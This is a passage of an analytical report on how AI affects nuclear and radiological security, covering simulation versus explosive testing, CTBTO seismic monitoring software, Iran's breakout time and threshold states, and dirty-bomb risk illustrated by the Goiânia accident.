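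Someone who knows how to grow an organism can make more of it from a small sample, so knowledge can partly make up for a lack of material. Knowing nuclear physics doesn't let anyone do the same with plutonium. The same improvement in a model's technical advice could therefore remove more of the remaining difficulty in making a biological weapon than in making a nuclear one.

But biology also shows the risk of relying on expert opinion. Most of Bajema and Zarka's interviewees agreed in 2025 that AI did not fundamentally change the risk from less-skilled groups. A year later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The two judgements don't quite contradict each other, since a group that gets help with synthesis may still be unable to manage production and delivery. But testing revealed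 a change that the interviews alone would not have shown. There is no comparable published test to show whether models' nuclear advice has improved in a similar way.

Bajema and Zarka complain that attention to biology may draw resources away from the other weapons. They have a point, although it is reasonable to put most tests where models are most likely to make a difference. For nuclear weapons, a few classified tests run by people who know the answers would probably achieve more than many public quizzes.

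### The Asilomar principles and the treaty conference

More than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference's secretariat adopted seven principles based on their discussions. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the principles on 18 June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

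Under the fourth principle, developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they lower practical barriers to proliferation, and support stronger oversight as risks rise. Under other principles, AI used in monitoring should meet existing standards of evidence and human accountability, and restrictions on dangerous capabilities should be combined with efforts to reduce the incentives for acquiring weapons. The attention to incentives is useful because the debate mostly concerns technical ability.

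The principles are not binding and contain no thresholds or timetable. Berke and colleagues present them as a first statement that later work should refine. Assessment before release is also harder for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because a developer cannot do it properly without a government's help. American companies can go to the NNSA if the agency has time. A developer elsewhere would need a comparable arrangement with its own government, but most governments have no nuclear weapon designers.

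The obvious place for governments to discuss this was the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had closed four weeks before the principles appeared. The conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Shared testing would have been difficult even if governments had been willing, because an international panel would need to know the correct answers about weapon design to check a model's, and the treaty exists partly to stop the nuclear-weapon states from passing them on.

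## Nuclear explosive testing: what simulation replaces and what monitoring detects

Weapon designers also need test results to check their calculations against, and for almost fifty years they got them by exploding weapons. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). No government has declared one since 2017. If AI simulation could replace explosive testing, a new nuclear power might never have to reveal itself by conducting a test. If AI made small explosions easier to detect, testing would become riskier for any state that still needed it.

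### What a test shows

A calculation predicts what a device will do, assuming its designers have understood everything that matters. A test also shows the effects of badly made parts and of factors nobody thought to include in the calculation. Before its first test, in October 2006, North Korea told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons (equivalent to 4,000 tonnes of TNT), but American intelligence put the result at less than 1 kiloton. American designers were similarly surprised by the underestimate they discovered after their three-year pause in testing.

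States have other reasons to test. Their armed forces may want a lighter warhead for a missile, or evidence that a weapon will not go off in a fire or a crash. A test also shows other governments that a country has the bomb, which no simulation can do. India and Pakistan sent each other that message with their tests in May 1998.

A state can acquire nuclear weapons without testing. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and South Africa built six weapons by 1989 and later dismantled them without exploding any. Both accepted a crude weapon because they could be fairly sure it would work.

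### How the United States manages without tests

The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in September 1992. Since then, its laboratories have had to establish that ageing copies of tested designs still work, which is easier than showing that a new design will. They call this work stockpile stewardship. Every year the laboratory directors advise the president on whether a test is needed, and they have not yet said that one is.

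The directors base this judgement partly on the records of more than 1,000 American tests. But when Livermore physicists began scanning old films of atmospheric tests with modern equipment, they found that some of the original measurements were off by 20 or 30 per cent. Errors that large matter a great deal when physicists use the measurements to check a computer program.

New data comes from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In Nevada, the laboratories use conventional explosives to study small amounts of plutonium in "subcritical" experiments, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear-weapon states all understand the test ban to prohibit explosions that start such a reaction, so subcritical experiments are allowed.

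The laboratories compare their supercomputer simulations with the old test records and the new experiments. If a simulation matches both, they have some reason to trust it on a question that neither covers, such as how a part will behave after another ten years in storage. Livermore's El Capitan was the world's fastest supercomputer when it was dedicated in January 2025, having reached 1.742 quintillion calculations a second in its qualifying run. Its main purpose is to simulate weapons in more detail than earlier machines could.

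### AI at the weapons laboratories

Governments with a long history of nuclear testing have an unusually good supply of data for using AI in weapons research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a Washington roundtable thought AI could automate parts of this research where much data has accumulated, such as simulations of explosions, ageing and safety. They considered these uses less risky than using AI in decisions about launching weapons.

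A common method is to train a predictive model on the results of many full simulations. The model can then estimate the result of a new case in seconds, so scientists can try thousands of variations and use the supercomputer only for the interesting ones. However, the model also reproduces any mistakes in the simulations it was trained on.

The laboratories have also adopted commercial language models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer designed for AI work. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from Livermore and Sandia can also use it. The NNSA has since added projects under the Genesis Mission. The laboratories have mostly disclosed machines and agreements. The results are largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much weapons work has sped up.

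### Whether simulation can replace a test

For a state with many past tests, simulation had replaced tests of existing weapons before the current generation of AI. AI makes the work faster and might give such a state enough confidence to field a modified design. The state's old test records help less the more that design differs from those it has tested. France carried out a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for its simulation programme. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that France and China strained the negotiations on a test ban by announcing that they needed further tests.

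A state without test data may not need a nuclear test to build a simple weapon, as South Africa's case suggests. AI simulation would then replace little. It could catch mistakes in the calculations and reduce the number of trials of non-nuclear parts, but the state would still need fissile material above all. Test monitoring also offers the least protection against this kind of programme, because there may be no explosion to detect.

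If AI could replace a nuclear test, it would most help a state that has no test data and wants an advanced weapon, such as a thermonuclear warhead small enough for a missile. But that state also has the least reason to trust the simulation. K. Santhanam, a senior Indian defence scientist who helped run India's 1998 tests, said in 2009 that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its planned yield. The Indian government and the scientists in charge of the weapon rejected this. If experts can disagree about the yield of a device they exploded and measured, a simulation alone is unlikely to settle whether a design would work for a state that has never tested one.

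More computing power would not solve this problem. Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe the real object. An AI agent can do much of the verification by itself, but validation requires measurements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the general point that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against some ground truth.

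An AI model could give a government two versions of a simulation that both match all of its laboratory measurements but predict different yields, one 20 kilotons and the other 1 kiloton. Running them on a bigger computer would make each prediction more precise but would not show which is right. Asking ten more AI models would not help much if they had all learned from the same measurements. A good model could suggest an experiment to distinguish the two versions, but somebody would have to carry it out, and no laboratory can reproduce all the conditions inside a nuclear explosion.

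An optimist could argue that a sufficiently capable AI could calculate everything from the known laws of physics. The same article's claim that machine learning cannot generate new facts from nothing doesn't refute this, because a designer mainly wants to know what follows from physics that is already understood. Better calculations from basic laws would leave a designer with fewer things to measure.

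Experience with fusion research is a better answer. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, opened in 2009. The laboratory's simulations indicated that it could reach ignition, the point at which a fusion experiment releases more energy than the laser delivers, by 2012. It did not, although Livermore had some of the best physicists, programs and computers in the world, and it succeeded only in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments. Before the successful attempt, Livermore scientists used a deep learning model that combined a large set of simulations with results from earlier laser shots to estimate the chance of ignition at more than 70 per cent. The prediction was useful, but it came after years of failed shots had shown where the simulations were wrong.

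A government might still deploy an untested advanced weapon if it thinks a warhead that probably works will deter an adversary. A confident prediction from an AI model could make leaders more willing to accept that reasoning. AI may therefore reduce the number of tests that governments believe they need, even where it cannot replace a test.

### The test-ban treaty and its sensors

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans them all. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to enforce the treaty, counts 188 states that have signed it and 179 that have ratified it (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia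 and the United States.

The treaty's monitoring network is already operating and will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, about 91 per cent of the total, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Sensor technology | What it detects | Certified stations | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|---|
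| Seismic, primary | Shock waves in the ground, reported continuously | 45 | 50 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same, with data sent on request | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 73 | 80 |

Seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground explosions. They can locate an event within hours, but earthquakes and large conventional explosions also produce seismic signals. Radioactive particles or gases can show that an explosion was nuclear, but they may take days or weeks to reach a station, if they escape from the ground at all. Large variations in the amount of radioactive xenon already in the atmosphere can also make a detection hard to interpret.

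### From raw signals to a list of events

The stations send their data to Vienna, where software records a detection whenever a signal rises above the usual background. A detection might be a wave from an earthquake, a late echo of one, or a passing lorry. The software then groups detections from different stations that appear to come from the same event, and estimates where and when that event happened. It produces a first automatic list within about an hour and fuller ones after about four and six hours. Human analysts remove false events from the last list and add missed ones to make the reviewed bulletin that member states receive.

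Matching the detections is the hardest step for the software. From 2001 the data centre relied on a program called Global Association, which divides the Earth's surface into a grid and tries combinations of detections for each cell. It depends on many settings that staff have to tune by hand.

In 2009 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell, Erik Sudderth and others started work on a replacement. Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, treat the task as one of Bayesian inference, which means starting with a probability and revising it as evidence comes in. The program looks for the set of events that makes this product largest:

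P(events) × P(detections, given those events)

The left-hand term reflects how often events of a given size happen in each place. The right-hand term depends on how waves travel, how sensitive each station is, and how often it gives false detections. NET-VISA learns most of these quantities from bulletins that analysts have corrected. It proposes possible events, reassigns detections among them, adjusts their times and locations, and repeats. It scores each event by comparing how probable the data are with and without it, and discards events that score below 1.

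As an invented example, suppose the odds of an event at a certain place and time are 1 to 1,000. Five stations record a matching wave, and each wave is ten times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. Three other stations, which had an even chance of picking up the event, recorded nothing, so each halves the odds. The score is 10⁵ × (½)³ ÷ 1,000, or 12.5, and the program keeps the event. With only three matching stations, the score would be 0.125, and the program would discard it. NET-VISA systematically accounts for the stations that recorded nothing, unlike a person scanning for matching signals.

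*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the older program, Global Association, and located events more accurately. Russell helped to create NET-VISA, but the data centre's own trials also found that it missed far fewer events. *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*, by Arora, Russell and colleagues, reports that an early version found some events that human analysts had overlooked.

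Most of these extra events are small earthquakes, so the 60 per cent reduction in missed events may not apply to nuclear tests. NET-VISA also uses past earthquakes to estimate where new events are likely, which could make it less likely to detect a test in a region with few earthquakes. The developers reduced that risk by giving every place some starting probability of an event, including those with no recorded earthquakes.

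Moore and Russell built a system that works from the full recorded waves instead of a list of detections, so it keeps weak signals that the detection step usually discards. On data from the western United States, it found about three times as many events as earlier methods. It does best where it can compare a new wave with those from past events nearby, so the gain may be smaller in regions with few recorded events.

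NET-VISA was slow to reach routine use. The data centre began running it alongside the old program in 2017, and analysts started using its results as a supplement in 2018. The member states' technical committee approved it as the new starting point for analysts' work in 2025, 16 years after the project began. This fits Allison and Herzog's claim that detection agencies are slow to adopt new tools. But an international body has good reason to be cautious, because governments have to trust its bulletin enough to base accusations against each other on it.

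Better software also cannot recover data from a station that is not working. In 2025 the network's communications were available 96.6 per cent of the time, short of the 99.5 per cent target, mainly because of long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Much of the equipment is old. Host countries must pay to maintain the auxiliary seismic stations, which some poorer countries struggle to do. The organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027 will not keep pace with inflation.

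### Telling explosions from earthquakes

After locating an event, analysts still need to determine what caused it. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two bodies of rock slide past each other, so they tend to produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Seismologists have compared these mixtures for decades, and the method works well for large events but is less certain for small ones, which only a few stations may record.

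In a 2023 study, Louisa Barama and colleagues trained a deep neural network on recordings of past underground nuclear tests, earthquakes and background noise. It correctly identified more than 95 per cent of the signals in its validation set. They also tried the network on North Korea's tests, which they had kept out of the training data, with promising results. This trial is a better test than the validation set because the network had not been trained on data from that region or testing programme.

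But few good recordings of nuclear explosions exist, and the lack of new tests makes it hard to get more. Earthquakes are also so common that false alarms would limit such a network to a first screening, as with Anthropic's classifier.

### What the North Korean tests showed

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century. The network detected all six of its tests, which took place in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. The first had a seismic magnitude of about 4.1 and the last about 6.1, so the ground movement from the last was roughly a hundred times larger. The first test was harder to detect than the last because the explosion was small and the network was far from complete.

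Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. A station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so nearly eight weeks after the 2013 test. The network found none after the 2009 test, although it recorded the seismic signal clearly. Because North Korea announced its tests, other governments did not need the xenon to know what had happened.

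All six explosions took place at a known site, and the government that carried them out wanted the world to notice. Detecting every declared test therefore does not establish that the network would detect a much smaller one that a government wanted to hide.

### The dispute over resumed testing

The CTBTO noted that in January 2026 the period since North Korea's last test became the longest without a nuclear test since 1945. By then this restraint was already in doubt. On 30 October 2025 President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant, and some listeners thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests the weapons, and that it already does so constantly without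 nuclear explosions. A few days after the order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but the order remained.

The United States then accused China and Russia of very small secret tests. In February 2026 it alleged that China had carried out one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty. The network may be unable to tell whether such a small event was a nuclear explosion, a conventional explosion or an earthquake. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it enters into force.

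The American government is trying to improve detection of such events. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel, surrounded by many kinds of sensor, to study explosions whose seismic signals are unusually weak for their size (NNSA, 2026). It will use the measurements to refine its detection algorithms and validate its models. Although the agency has some of the world's most powerful computers, it still needed a real explosion to check its calculations, for much the same reason that a weapon designer would.

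AI might find more of these faint events and rank them better. But it might not settle an accusation, because a government that denies a test can also deny that the algorithm is reliable. The accuser would need to show other governments the data and the method, which intelligence agencies are often unwilling to do.

The United States may have the most to lose if testing resumes. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists expect other nations to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, so each new one would add much more to its records than to America's. Better AI would increase that advantage by letting Chinese designers learn more from every explosion. Supporters of American testing argue that the United States should not hold back alone if its rivals are already cheating, but the evidence of cheating is disputed,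 and the American laboratories have not said they need a test.

Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russia weakened the treaty too, by withdrawing its ratification in 2023.

The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear-armed states to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites to show each other that no banned explosions are taking place there. American and Chinese officials have discussed something similar. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reports that China raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities, including the American national laboratories. 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report, says the officials also talked about visits to test sites. In October the talks were still informal,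 and Reuters could not confirm them.

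## Breakout time and threshold states

A nuclear test comes late in a weapons programme, and a state with a simple design may never conduct one. Governments that want earlier warning watch the fissile material, and the figure they quote most often is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon after deciding to do so. For uranium, analysts usually count one significant quantity enriched to about 90 per cent as enough.

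Building a usable weapon takes longer than the breakout time. After breakout, a state still has to build the weapon and, if it wants more than a crude explosive, fit it to a missile or aircraft. News reports often confuse the two timelines and describe a state with a two-week breakout time as "two weeks from a bomb".

Detection time is how long outsiders take to notice the attempt and become sure enough to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs 8 weeks to make the material and another 40 to finish a weapon. If inspectors discover the attempt after 4 weeks, other governments have 4 weeks left before the material is complete and 44 before the weapon is. The 4 weeks before the material is complete matter most, because it is still at a known plant. Once the state has moved it to a hidden workshop, other governments may not know where to look, even if they have months left.

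### Why estimates differ

Published estimates of breakout time depend heavily on the starting stock, because a state that already holds uranium enriched to 60 per cent has done nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching to 5 per cent uranium-235 means removing about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5 to 60 per cent means removing about 128 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about 4 more.

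Estimates also depend on how many centrifuges are working, which outsiders may not know. In November 2024 Iran prepared to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that this would not lengthen the breakout time. It expected Iran to keep enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent and installing advanced centrifuges, which could even shorten the breakout time.

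Analysts also disagree about whether breakout estimates should include the time needed to build a bomb. Before June 2025, published estimates for Iran were in days or weeks, but American intelligence agencies, which included building the bomb, thought it would need three to six months, according to Middle East Eye (2026), citing Reuters. Most estimates also assume that everything goes to plan, though the record of Iraq and Libya gives little reason to expect that.

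### Iran's stockpile

Iran is the only party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons that has produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to that level on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from how the enrichment plants had operated in the past.

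The IAEA's yardstick for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 60 per cent, that amount is contained in about 41.7 kilograms of uranium:

25 ÷ 0.60 = 41.7

440.9 ÷ 41.7 = 10.6

This is the source of the widely repeated claim that Iran has enough for ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

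The answer is not a count of weapons, because the yardstick is only for accounting. The material is also a compound, uranium hexafluoride, not metal. The true result is probably a little lower, because further enrichment would leave some of the uranium-235 in the waste and "up to 60 per cent" is an upper limit.

The IAEA cannot say how much of the stock exists now, or where it is. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western powers believe most of it survived the bombing. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that the agency estimates more than 200 kilograms are in tunnels at Isfahan and at the Natanz site. By the same measure, 200 kilograms would be just under five significant quantities.

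Iran also had 6,024.4 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent. That stock contained as much as 301 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 265 kilograms in the 60 per cent stock. The 5 per cent stock gets far less attention because it needs much more enrichment.

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed one of Iran's three operating enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

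The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. In September they agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium stock.

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran repeated what it had written a few days earlier, that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran that is still going on. Strikes in this war damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely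 damaged a heavy water plant.

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but not to any of the bombed sites. That month the board noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about Iran's previously declared material (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors' basic task is to rule out diversion, and they can no longer do that for this material, though the finding does not show that Iran diverted it.

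On 9 September the board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over an older dispute about uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the referral. They told the board that it had put off this step several times since June 2025 and that Iran's cooperation had not improved, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The council can impose sanctions, but ABC News considers them unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes.

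Inspectors have still not seen the new Isfahan plant. In a confidential report in November, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Reuters adds that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, although one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. Iran says attackers hit the plant, but nobody outside the country can confirm this. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

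### How long Iran would need now

Estimates of how much the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear program varied. A leaked report from American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while other American officials put it at about two years. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

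American intelligence agencies settled on an estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to finish a bomb, and in May 2026 that estimate had not changed, despite two months of war. It is compatible with the institute's conclusion, which covered only the known plants. Iran might have centrifuges elsewhere, because the IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them.

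In a summary of the Reuters story for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, Bulin suggests that the estimate did not change because setting Iran back further would require removing or destroying the enriched uranium. That makes sense, because even a small surviving plant could make substantial progress towards weapons-grade uranium if it started with material already at 60 per cent. But the estimate might also have stayed the same because analysts had little new information. Without inspectors, nobody can give a reliable breakout time for Iran, and a precise figure in days should arouse suspicion.

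### Which part AI could shorten

Since design work can overlap with the production of material, a simplified formula for the time to a weapon is:

T(weapon) = the longer of T(material) and T(design and engineering), plus T(assembly)

Suppose a state with no plant needs 60 months to make the material for a weapon. Design and engineering take 24 months and can be done during that time. Assembly then takes 6 months, so the state would have a weapon after 66 months. If AI halved the time for everything except the material, the total would be 63 months, a saving of less than 5 per cent. Now suppose another state has a working plant and highly enriched uranium. It needs 1 month for the material, 12 months for design and engineering, which start at the same time, and then 3 months for assembly, or 15 months in all. The same help from AI would cut this to 7.5 months.

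These numbers are invented, and halving the engineering time is a generous assumption because parts still have to be made and tested. But the formula helps explain why the same AI model could matter little in one country and a great deal in another. Material time depends mainly on a country's existing stock and plants, and enrichment is hard to speed up. Time for design, engineering and planning depends more on skilled people, and AI agents can already do some of that work.

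Before June 2025, Iran resembled the second state. If it could have made the material in weeks, most of the three to six months must have been for building the bomb, so faster engineering might have saved significant time. But Iran may have had less to learn than a beginner. Western officials suspect that it ran a secret weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. AI might replace some of their calculations and planning, but less of their practical experience.

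Breakout time ends when the material for a weapon is ready, so it would not reflect any help AI gives with the engineering that follows. A breakout estimate could stay the same for years while the time from material to weapon fell by half. Analysts who expect AI to speed up engineering should therefore publish separate estimates for the two stages, with the assumptions behind each.

AI could lengthen or shorten detection time, since it can help both to hide a programme and to find one. At Isfahan, however, the IAEA saw the vehicles and knew which tunnels mattered, but could not see what was inside. Better software might have spotted the traffic sooner, but it could not have given inspectors access to the tunnels.

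### Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia

A threshold state has most of the technology for nuclear weapons but has not made any. Japan is the clearest example. It has enriched uranium and reprocessed used fuel for decades, and keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, which is over 1,000 significant quantities. Because Japan already has the material, its timeline for building a weapon would depend mainly on engineering, which AI could speed up. But Japan has plenty of good engineers, so AI would not give it an ability it lacks. All of its nuclear material is also under safeguards, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if any went missing.

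South Korea has a large reactor industry and advanced missiles, but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its agreement with the United States has long restricted both, although Washington said in 2025 that it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing. Until South Korea has such a plant, it resembles the first state in the example above, and AI would shorten its timeline to a weapon only a little, far less than a civil enrichment plant would.

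Saudi Arabia is not yet a threshold state. It has no power reactors in operation, and whether it may enrich uranium has long been a central issue in its talks with the United States about buying some. The country would still need years to build enrichment plants, however much its engineers learned from AI.

Ranking the three countries by intent instead of capability almost reverses the order. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 per cent of the public want their own nuclear weapons, although the government remains committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan, the most capable of the three, declared in 1967 that it would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them on its territory.

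Breakout time measures a country's ability to build a nuclear weapon, not its intent. Japan has had a short breakout time for decades without building a weapon. Intent can change faster than a country can build a plant to produce fissile material, for instance if South Korea stopped trusting the United States to defend it. If a country that already had the material decided to build a weapon, AI could shorten the time its allies had to dissuade it.

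## Dirty bombs and whether AI changes the risk

A dirty bomb needs only radioactive sources of the kind already in civilian use, not fissile material, so it has no equivalent of breakout time. The strongest reassurance about AI and nuclear weapons, that software cannot make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, therefore does not apply to dirty bombs.

A dirty bomb would also do far less harm than a nuclear weapon. *What is a dirty bomb and how dangerous is the weapon* (Scribner, 2026) summarises advice from American health and nuclear agencies that the explosion itself is the main danger, and that the radiation would probably not cause serious illness straight away except in people very close to the blast. The larger effects would be evacuation, an expensive clean-up and fear. *Scary intel drops are their own kind of dirty bomb* (Croucher, 2026) quotes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,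 which calls a dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption".

Nobody has carried out a dirty bomb attack, so estimates of the harm are predictions. The best guide to its scale is an accident in Brazil.

### Goiânia, 1987

Around the end of 1985 a private radiotherapy clinic in the city of Goiânia moved to new premises. It left behind a treatment machine containing radioactive caesium and did not tell the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. In September 1987 two people looking for scrap metal took the source home and broke it open without knowing what it was. A junkyard owner bought the remains, which glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look and took fragments home. Several days later one of the people who had fallen ill suspected that the capsule was the cause and took it to the public health department.

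The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) gives most of the figures below. The number of burns comes from the IAEA's catalogue entry for that report.

| Consequence | Number |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 |
| People with radiation burns | 28 |
| People contaminated | 249 |
| People screened | about 112,000 |
| People evacuated | 200, from 41 houses |
| Houses demolished | 7 |
| Radioactive waste | 3,500 cubic metres, more than 275 lorry loads |

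About one in 450 people screened was contaminated. The main contamination covered roughly one square kilometre, but a helicopter had to survey 67 square kilometres of the city, and cars with detectors drove more than 2,000 kilometres of road. The clean-up lasted until March 1988.

Public alarm caused some of the cost. Under strong political and social pressure, the authorities evacuated houses at about a tenth of the lowest radiation level at which international bodies recommended acting. They also set limits for the later clean-up well below what a cost-benefit analysis would have suggested. The IAEA attributes the large volume of waste directly to these choices.

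Using the Goiânia accident as a model for an attack may overstate the likely deaths from radiation and understate the likely cost. Goiânia's victims handled the material for days without knowing the danger, and some ate with contaminated hands. After an explosion, people would know that something was wrong and could leave. An attack in the centre of a capital might close offices and transport that are worth far more than the houses in Goiânia.

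### Why no attack has succeeded

Some people have threatened or allegedly planned dirty bomb attacks. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a package of radioactive material in a Moscow park and told a television station where to find it, but did not set it off. In 2002 the United States arrested Jose Padilla, an American accused of discussing a dirty bomb with al-Qaeda. The alleged plot was still in its early stages. A court convicted him of other terrorism offences in 2007, but the charges did not mention the plot.

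The most recent allegation concerns a state, Iran. On 16 November 2026 CNN reported that the United States had intelligence that Iran was developing plans to attack senior officials in Washington with a dirty bomb or a chemical weapon. CNN's sources thought Iran was giving itself options, not preparing an imminent strike, and Croucher writes that officials disagree about Iran's ability and willingness to attack. The White House said the United States faced no credible threat at the time, and Iran called the report baseless.

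Writers usually give four reasons for the lack of a successful attack: few groups want to carry one out, radioactive material endangers whoever handles it, owners guard their sources, and ordinary weapons are easier to use.

Security cannot be the whole explanation, because it has often been poor. In Goiânia, two people with no plan removed a dangerous radioactive source from a half-demolished clinic.

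The danger to the handler is a more convincing obstacle, and Goiânia shows how serious it can be. It would not deter someone willing to die, but an attacker who falls ill early may not complete the attack. Phillip Bleek of the Middlebury Institute says in *What Iran Needs to Build a ‘Dirty Bomb’ and Use It* (O'Connor, 2026) that the more consequential a radiological weapon would be, the less feasible it is. The technical barrier is therefore low only for devices that would do little harm.

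That makes ordinary weapons look better by comparison. Carl Peterson, an analyst at Militant Wire, told O'Connor that most casualties of a dirty bomb would probably come from the blast, not the radiation. A group that wants to kill people would therefore take on extra work and risk for very few extra deaths. This is probably the main reason dirty bomb attacks have been so rare, since many of the groups that governments feared most have aimed at mass killing. It explains less about a group or state that wants disruption, which might value the contamination for its own sake. For such attackers, the only explanations left are low motive and the practical difficulties.

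A lack of motive is hard to establish, because the main evidence for it is the lack of attacks. The record is also short. Even if the chance of a successful attack had been 9 per cent in every year since 1995, there would have been about a one in 20 chance of reaching 2026 without one. Specialists have not treated the threat as remote. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) says terrorists are more likely to seek an improvised nuclear device or a radiological one than to obtain a finished nuclear weapon. Margarita Kalinina-Pohl, also of the Middlebury Institute, told O'Connor that the threat of a crude dirty bomb is credible.

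### What planning help could add

None of the four explanations is that attackers lacked information. Books, news reports and official documents have described the general idea of a dirty bomb for decades. A language model that explained it would give attackers almost no additional help.

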